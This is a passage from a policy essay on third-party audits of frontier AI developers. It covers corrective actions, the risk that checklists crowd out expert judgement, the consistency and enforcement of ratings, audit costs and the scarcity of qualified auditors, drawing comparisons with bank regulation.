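Each corrective action would have an owner and a deadline. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could name, before the review, the key areas where noncompliance would delay actions such as deploying a model. They warn that this could encourage hasty, inadequate fixes, so the auditor should retest before closing a serious finding.

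The full examination could happen once a year, with a smaller review at each major release. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff may behave better around a scheduled review. That is less of a problem at a release, when good behaviour is most useful.

### Would the checklist crowd out the judgement?

Checklist items with definite answers are easier to finish, defend and report than an argument about whether a test was good enough. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors can easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what is riskiest. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a measure will work on the measure instead of what it was meant to capture. This can happen even when a standard allows judgement, as it did with the auditors who applied AS 2 mechanically.

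It would help if the contract limited the checklist to a fifth of the auditor's hours, the expert reviewers chose their questions before anyone started on the checklist, and the report opened with the reviewers' conclusions. A company could still announce that it had passed 19 items out of 20, and some readers would look no further. The auditor could at least require, as a condition of the work, that the company never publish the count without the ratings.

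### Comparing and enforcing judgements

State and federal bank examiners differed systematically even with a shared rating scale, so two reviewers of AI developers might differ more. With only a dozen developers, one panel could assess the same question at all of them in the same year, which would be impossible with thousands of banks. The CFPB does something similar when it reviews one product at several lenders. But a panel with a blind spot would miss the same problem everywhere. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that oversees auditors and sometimes has a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They would also measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

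A regulator can't easily penalize a company for a disputed rating, but it can enforce the corrective action that follows from it. For example, if an auditor judges that a developer's biology tests were too weak, the corrective action could be to repeat them by 1 March with ten attempts at each task. The next auditor can then check whether the developer did so. The OCC and the FDIC similarly enforce a standard that depends on judgement.

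Unlike those agencies, however, a private auditor has no statutory authority. Illinois can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one. The effect of a finding that the framework is inadequate would depend on publicity or on the developer's earlier agreement to delay a release.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level of assurance costs $1 million or more. The company's staff would also have to spend time on interviews and documents, but the leading developers have enough money and staff for this.

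Qualified people are scarcer than money for auditing AI developers. If each of a dozen developers needed four technical experts for four months a year, the audits would take 16 people working full time. Even 16 would be hard to find, because they would need to understand dangerous capabilities, be free to criticize the companies and be willing to work for less than those companies pay. Many of the people with the right knowledge own shares in a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of that developer but let them contribute if they disclose their holdings. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers.

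Dividing the work would let the available experts cover more reviews. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance reviews but poorly for knowledge of AI, and rate evaluation groups such as METR the other way round. They suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluation group for the technical work. Accountants could then complete the checklist and most of the record tests, leaving the experts to make the key judgements. The accounting firms might not want the job, because the market is tiny by their standards and a mistake could embarrass them.

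If there are still too few experts, it would be better for auditors to examine fewer judgements each year than to replace that work with more checklist items. A report is less misleading if auditors state that they did not assess biological risk than if they mark it "yes" because the developer has a testing policy.
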